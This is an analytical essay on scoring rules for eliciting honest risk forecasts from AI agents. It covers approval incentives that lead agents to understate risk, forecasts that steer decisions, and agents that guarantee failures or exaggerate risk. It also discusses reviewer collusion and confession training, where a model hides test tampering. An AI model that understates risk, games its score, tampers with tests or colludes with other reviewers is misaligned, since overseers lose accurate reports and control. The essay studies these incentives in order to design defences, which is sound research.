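A model could also report a list of simulated losses, from which the trainer would calculate the quantile and the average of the worst losses (ES). The calculated ES would then never be below the quantile. Asadi and Li (2026) train a neural network this way in *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*. The network generates possible market movements, and a joint score compares the risk they imply with what happened to the S&P 500. Their training needs gradients through the score itself, so they replace its sudden step at the quantile with a smooth curve.

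For a language model, the difficulty is producing enough accurate samples. In the engineer's example, even a model that sampled perfectly would have a standard error of about $44,500 in its ES after 1,000 simulated losses. Language models are also poor at sampling from a stated distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to sample more accurately and typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution they hadn't been trained on. But for long-tailed distributions, the training data replaced the most extreme values with the limits of a chosen range, so it wouldn't teach a model how large the rarest losses could be.

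## When the reporting system gains from its report

The honesty results in earlier sections assume that a reporter cares only about its expected penalty. But a low estimate of the risk can win an AI agent permission to work unsupervised or save its developer money. When the risk is rare, even a small gain can outweigh the expected penalty for understating it.

### Approval that depends on the report

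Suppose the engineer is more likely to let an agent act alone when it reports a lower failure probability, and the agent's training rewards it for acting alone. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze this conflict. Let p be the true failure probability, q the reported one, w_C the weight on the Brier score and w_A the value of approval to the agent. If the chance of approval is 1 − q, the part of the expected reward that depends on the report is

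w_A(1 − q) − w_C(q − p)².

This is highest at

q = p − w_A/(2w_C),

or at zero if that number is negative. The agent's best report therefore inflates its confidence by w_A/(2w_C).

If w_A is a tenth of w_C, the shift is five percentage points. An agent with a failure probability of 28% then reports 23%, and one with a risk of 5% or less reports zero. The log score distorts small risks less, because the shift shrinks along with the risk. With the same weights, an agent with a risk of 0.1% reports about 0.091%.

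Many approval rules have a cutoff instead. If the engineer approves every task with a reported risk of at most t, an agent with a higher risk p gains by reporting t whenever

w_A > w_C(p − t)².

If the engineer accepts only a reported risk of zero, hiding a risk of p lowers the agent's expected reward by w_C p². That is 0.078w_C for a risk of 28%, 0.0001w_C for 1% and a millionth of w_C for 0.1%. So as approval becomes more valuable, the agent stops reporting the rarest risks first. The log score also helps here, but not enough. With a cutoff of 0.01% and a true risk of 0.1%, the expected penalty for understating the risk is about 1,700 times as large as under Brier, but the agent still gains by understating it if approval is worth more than 0.0014w_C.

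An engineer who expects this can set a stricter cutoff. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 20% and w_A is a hundredth of w_C. With a cutoff of 10%, agents with risks between 10% and 20% all report 10%, while those with higher risks would lose more from the score by lying than they would gain from approval. The engineer approves the right tasks, although many of the reports are false. Lovén and colleagues show that this works under the Brier score only if approval is worth the same on every task and w_A/w_C is at most the square of the highest acceptable risk. For an acceptable risk of 1%, approval could be worth at most a ten-thousandth of w_C. If it is worth more, even a cutoff of zero lets some unacceptable risks through.

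The trilemma in the paper's title arises when a task's true risk is above the cutoff. The agent then can't take the most useful action, report honestly and get approval, so it has to ask for permission, understate the risk or choose a safer, less useful action. The argument requires an honest report on each task, not just calibration overall. If an agent's average risk were below the cutoff, it could report that average on every task, be calibrated and always get approval.

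Lovén and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, with 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. They drew up to 32 answers per task and selected one using a formula that combined a Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a cutoff. They tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the cutoff and the random seed. With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the average Brier penalty by 41% compared with no bonus. On tasks the model got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 when the cutoff was 0.7, compared with 19% without selection. All five of the paper's hypothesis tests had the same outcomes on two other small models.

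The experiment confirms that this reward favors overconfident answers, but it didn't train any model on the reward. It used average token probabilities as confidence numbers because, in an earlier run, the model stated 100% confidence for 93% of the selected answers. The tasks above the cutoff also failed far more often than the harms in a tail risk report would occur.

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, commitment and separate roles. Under both, the agent gives up acting alone on tasks above the cutoff. With commitment, the agent follows a policy, fixed in advance, of reporting honestly and handing risky tasks to a person or a more capable system. Commitment requires a competent substitute and a way to enforce honest reports, and the paper assumes that both exist.

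When the roles are separate, a critic reports the risk, and its training rewards only accuracy. The critic has to know as much about the risk as the agent does. Small errors matter because the share of unacceptable tasks that get through grows in proportion to the critic's errors, while its average Brier penalty grows only with their square. Separating the roles also does not remove ordinary overconfidence. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent's estimates were still far too optimistic.

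A decision maker who knows what the reporter stands to gain can cancel that gain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who uses a rain forecast to choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, so the forecaster's total reward is a proper score.

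A developer who wrote a reward for autonomy into training could cancel it in this way, but the agent would then have no incentive to seek autonomy. A gain that nobody can measure, such as one from a goal a model picked up during training, is harder to cancel. Boutilier shows that limits on the unknown gain also limit the misreporting. Under the Brier score, if no false report can gain the agent more than δ, its best report is within √(δ/w_C) of the truth. Keeping the error below 0.1 percentage points therefore requires a w_C at least a million times as large as δ.

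### Forecasts that drive a decision

A reporter with no interest in approval can still have a reason to lie if its forecasts determine which action someone takes. Suppose an agent knows that plan A fails 30% of the time and plan B fails 95% of the time. The engineer will choose the plan with the lower reported risk and apply the Brier score to that plan's forecast alone. If the agent is honest, the engineer chooses A, and the agent expects a penalty of 0.21. If the agent claims that A fails 99% of the time, the engineer chooses B and never checks the claim about A. The agent expects a penalty of only 0.0475 for its honest forecast about B.

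*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example, in which a company uses a prediction market to choose between solar and wind power. The market pays each expert for improving the previous forecast. It currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead claims that wind can't succeed, the company will choose solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no score makes a single expert's honest forecasts strictly best if the decision maker picks an action deterministically.

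Approval decisions have the same problem when blocked tasks never run. A blocked task has no outcome and therefore no penalty, so an agent that cares only about its score has a reason to get uncertain tasks blocked. Lovén and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every report receives a score.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly best for every action if each action has some chance of being chosen and the decision maker divides the score by that chance. Suppose the engineer takes the plan that looks better 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time. When the engineer tries the less favored plan, the penalty for its forecast is multiplied by 100. On average, each forecast then carries the same penalty as if the engineer had tried both plans, so the agent can't gain by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who grades one random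 question per exam and gives proportionally more weight to questions that are less likely to be graded, so students have no reason to neglect those questions.

The drawback is that the engineer must sometimes take an action that looks worse. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a failed patch, but nobody should run a plan with a serious risk of catastrophe just to check a forecast. Dividing by a small probability also makes the scores noisy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences, so the decision no longer determines what gets scored. For a coding agent, a proxy could be the result of running each plan in a sandbox before choosing one.

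In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome for a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. If the decision maker wants the highest expected value, a score that never discourages the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the variance, would favor actions with predictable results. In one of their examples, an expert scored with the Brier score prefers recommending an action that is certain to turn out badly over the best action, whose result is uncertain.

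Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project. Owning shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action, and the number of shares it buys at different prices shows how much it expects the project to be worth. The expert must not be able to bet against the project, since it would then profit from bad advice. For AI harms, the expected value could be minus the mean loss, or minus the probability of a loss above $10,000 if the company only wants to minimize that probability.

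### Reporters that can change the outcome

An agent that does the work itself can make outcomes predictable more directly. The expected Brier penalty for an honest report, p(1 − p), is zero when either failure or success is certain, so an agent with a 10% risk of failure can reduce its penalty as much by guaranteeing the failure as by preventing it. Deleting a file to guarantee failure is usually easier than making a patch completely reliable. Small changes are less of a concern for rare risks, because slightly lowering a risk that is below one half reduces the penalty.

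An extra penalty of 1 for every failure fixes this. The honest total becomes

p(1 − p) + p = 2p − p²,

which rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. The best report is still p, because the extra penalty doesn't depend on the report. The reward for correct answers in RLCR has the same effect.

The logarithmic joint score needs no such addition, because its lowest expected score, which an honest report achieves, is log ES, and this already falls when the real tail risk falls. An agent that recommends a plan under this score would also do best by choosing the plan with the lowest ES and reporting that plan's true quantile and ES. This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which applies to a decision maker who wants the highest expected value.

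But adding a term that depends only on the outcome can undo this benefit. Such a term is harmless when the reporter can't affect the loss, and an auditor might add one to make scores easier to read. For example, subtracting log L gives a penalty of zero to a correct forecast of a constant loss. Suppose an agent must choose between a plan that always loses $100,000 and one that is equally likely to lose $100 or $10,000. At α = 0.99, the expected penalties for honest reports under the original score are 11.5 and 9.2, so the agent prefers the second plan. After the subtraction they are 0 and 2.3, so it prefers the certain loss of $100,000. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work by Shi and others on scores for experts who can affect the outcome, designed to reward only helpful actions.

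A report can also change the outcome because people act on it, an effect researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the engineer checks an agent's work more carefully when it reports a higher risk, so that a report of q makes the true risk 0.3 − 0.5q. A report of 20% is exactly right and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. A report of 27.5% lowers the true risk to about 16% and the expected penalty to 0.149, so the agent does best by exaggerating the risk.

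Every smooth, strictly proper score has this problem, including the Brier score. When a report matches the resulting risk, a tiny change in the report has no direct effect on the expected penalty, because the score is proper. But the change also moves the true risk, and the expected penalty for an honest report moves with it. For the Brier score, that penalty has a slope of 1 − 2p, which is zero only at one half. For any such score, the slope is zero at one probability at most. At every other probability, a system whose report influences the risk can gain from a small lie.

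Some forecasts make themselves true. If a reported risk of 50% or more makes a team withdraw its support, the chance that the project fails might rise from 40% to 95%. Reports of 40% and 95% would then both be accurate, but their expected penalties are 0.24 and 0.0475, so an agent that minimizes its expected penalty would report 95% and make the project more likely to fail.

An auditor can remove this incentive by sealing a random sample of reports until the outcomes are known, and scoring only those. An agent that doesn't know which reports are sealed does best by reporting the risk that would apply if nobody read its report. But nobody can act on a warning in a sealed report.

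### Penalties that nobody collects

Honesty also depends on the reporter actually receiving the penalty after a failure. Suppose the auditor always collects the penalty after a success but only a share s of it after a failure. The expected Brier penalty is then

sp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

and the best report is

q = sp/(1 − p + sp).

With a true risk of 1% and s = 0.1, the best report is about 0.1%. If the auditor never collects after a failure, the best report is zero for any risk below 100%. The log score gives the same answers.

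This can happen by accident in training. If a serious failure crashes the environment and the trainer discards 90% of the crashed runs, then s is 0.1, and the model learns to report about a tenth of its true risk. A similar problem affects the quantile and ES if the auditor counts losses only up to a limit. In the engineer's table, a limit of $10,000 lowers the best ES report at α = 0.99 from $100,250 to $5,250.

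A bankrupt company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) describes existential risks as an extreme case, since such a catastrophe may leave nobody to hold liable or to collect damages.

If s is known and constant, the auditor can restore honesty by dividing the penalty after a failure by s. This doesn't help if the reporter has run out of money, because it can't pay a larger penalty either. The auditor could instead take a deposit beforehand and return what remains once the outcome is known. A deposit can cover the Brier penalty, which has a maximum, but not the log penalty, which has none. For a catastrophe that nobody survives, only a payment before the event can affect incentives, so its size has to depend on an estimate of the risk.

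### Comparing reporters when nobody sees the truth

If no outcome is available, an auditor can score reports against one another. This approach is called peer prediction, a name Frongillo and Waggoner trace to a 2005 paper by Miller and others.

Suppose two reviewers separately examine plans, 10% of which are dangerous. A dangerous plan alarms each reviewer with probability 0.8, and a safe plan does so with probability 0.1. If one reviewer finds a plan alarming, the other has a 43% chance of finding it alarming too. If the first doesn't, the chance is 12%. The auditor converts the first reviewer's answer into one of these two forecasts and scores it against the second reviewer's answer. If the second reviewer is honest, the first does best by being honest too. A reviewer who finds a plan alarming expects a Brier penalty of 0.245 for saying so and 0.343 for calling it safe.

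The weakness is that both reviewers can lower their penalties by lying together. If they both call every plan safe, the average penalty falls from 0.127 to 0.014.

Since work by Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, many methods have compared reporters' answers over several tasks. One approach rewards reviewers for agreeing about the same plan and subtracts how often their answers match on different plans. Calling everything safe then earns nothing. But the reviewers could still agree to flag plans for an irrelevant reason, such as the programming language:

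| What both reviewers do | Average penalty, single-task method | Average reward, multi-task method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report honestly | 0.127 | 0.088 |
| Call every plan safe | 0.014 | 0 |
| Flag the half of plans written in one language | 0.170 | 0.5 |

Each method stops one kind of false agreement, but another kind scores higher than honest reporting. Frongillo and Waggoner report that a mechanism by Kong achieves the strongest possible form of truthfulness with a fixed number of questions. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about how the tasks and the reporters' information are related, and an irrelevant signal that the reporters share can violate those assumptions.

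AI systems might agree on a falsehood without communicating, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and different models may learn from similar data. The three models in the coding experiments by Kaddour and colleagues usually agreed with one another and were usually wrong, so a method that rewarded agreement would have rewarded their errors.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 20% would say so. An expert who gave that answer receives ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while one who disagreed receives ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers.

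The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually think that view is more common than other people expect, and so expects the best reward for stating it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by being honest if enough of the others are. The original method needs many respondents, but Frongillo and Waggoner describe newer versions that work with three people answering one question each.

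Trout proposes using the truth serum to set fees for AI developers. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk of disaster. The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. Developers know the most about their own systems, but they would pay less if the estimates were low.

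Trout suggests countering that conflict of interest by making the truth serum payments very large or by ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. The government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. It would also ban participants from running their own surveys beforehand, because the method requires people's predictions about others to come from their private information.

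Ignoring a developer's own estimate removes its direct gain from understating risk but may give it a reason to exaggerate, since higher estimates could raise competitors' fees. Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more empirical testing. Even if it works as intended, it rewards honest opinions about disasters that may never have happened. If most experts overlook the same danger, their honest answers will set the fee too low.

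### Training models to confess

Developers can also ask the model itself what went wrong. In confession training, a model finishes its task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it was unsure. A judge, usually another model, rewards the report for being complete and accurate.

Supporters argue that admitting a fault is the easiest way to earn this reward, because checking a fault the model has reported takes less work than searching its whole answer for unknown ones. A model also can't predict with certainty which omissions the judge will notice, so telling the truth is safer than guessing.

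Critics reply that this holds only for faults the judge can recognize. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a test. If it doesn't report this, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If it confesses, there is a 5% chance that the judge won't understand the explanation and will mark it as wrong. If the penalties are equal, the model does better by staying silent or admitting something trivial. Confession is the better choice only if the penalty for the omission is more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession.

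A deeper objection is that the model could learn to predict what the judge will believe and report that. This strategy earns the same reward as honesty when the judge is right and a higher one when the judge is wrong, so the judge's rewards never favor honesty. Supporters doubt that the model would learn this strategy, because they expect training to strengthen tendencies the model already has. If honest reporting starts out strong enough, it could survive some mistaken rewards.

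Trainers can also set up tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat. They then know whether the model cheated, so they can reward a confession that an ordinary judge couldn't verify. The honesty may not carry over to other tasks, particularly if the model can recognize the planted ones. Other proposals are to give the judge more computing power than the model and to give the model a bigger bonus for confessing a more serious fault.

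Confessions could help an auditor by revealing failures otherwise missing from the record, but they create a new conflict of interest if the same model also predicts its own failures. Suppose a model reports a failure probability of 0.1% and then fails. Its Brier penalty is 0.998 if it confesses and 0.000001 if it convinces the judge that the task succeeded. A trainer who uses both confessions and forecasts should therefore not use a model's confessions to determine the outcomes against which its own forecasts are scored.
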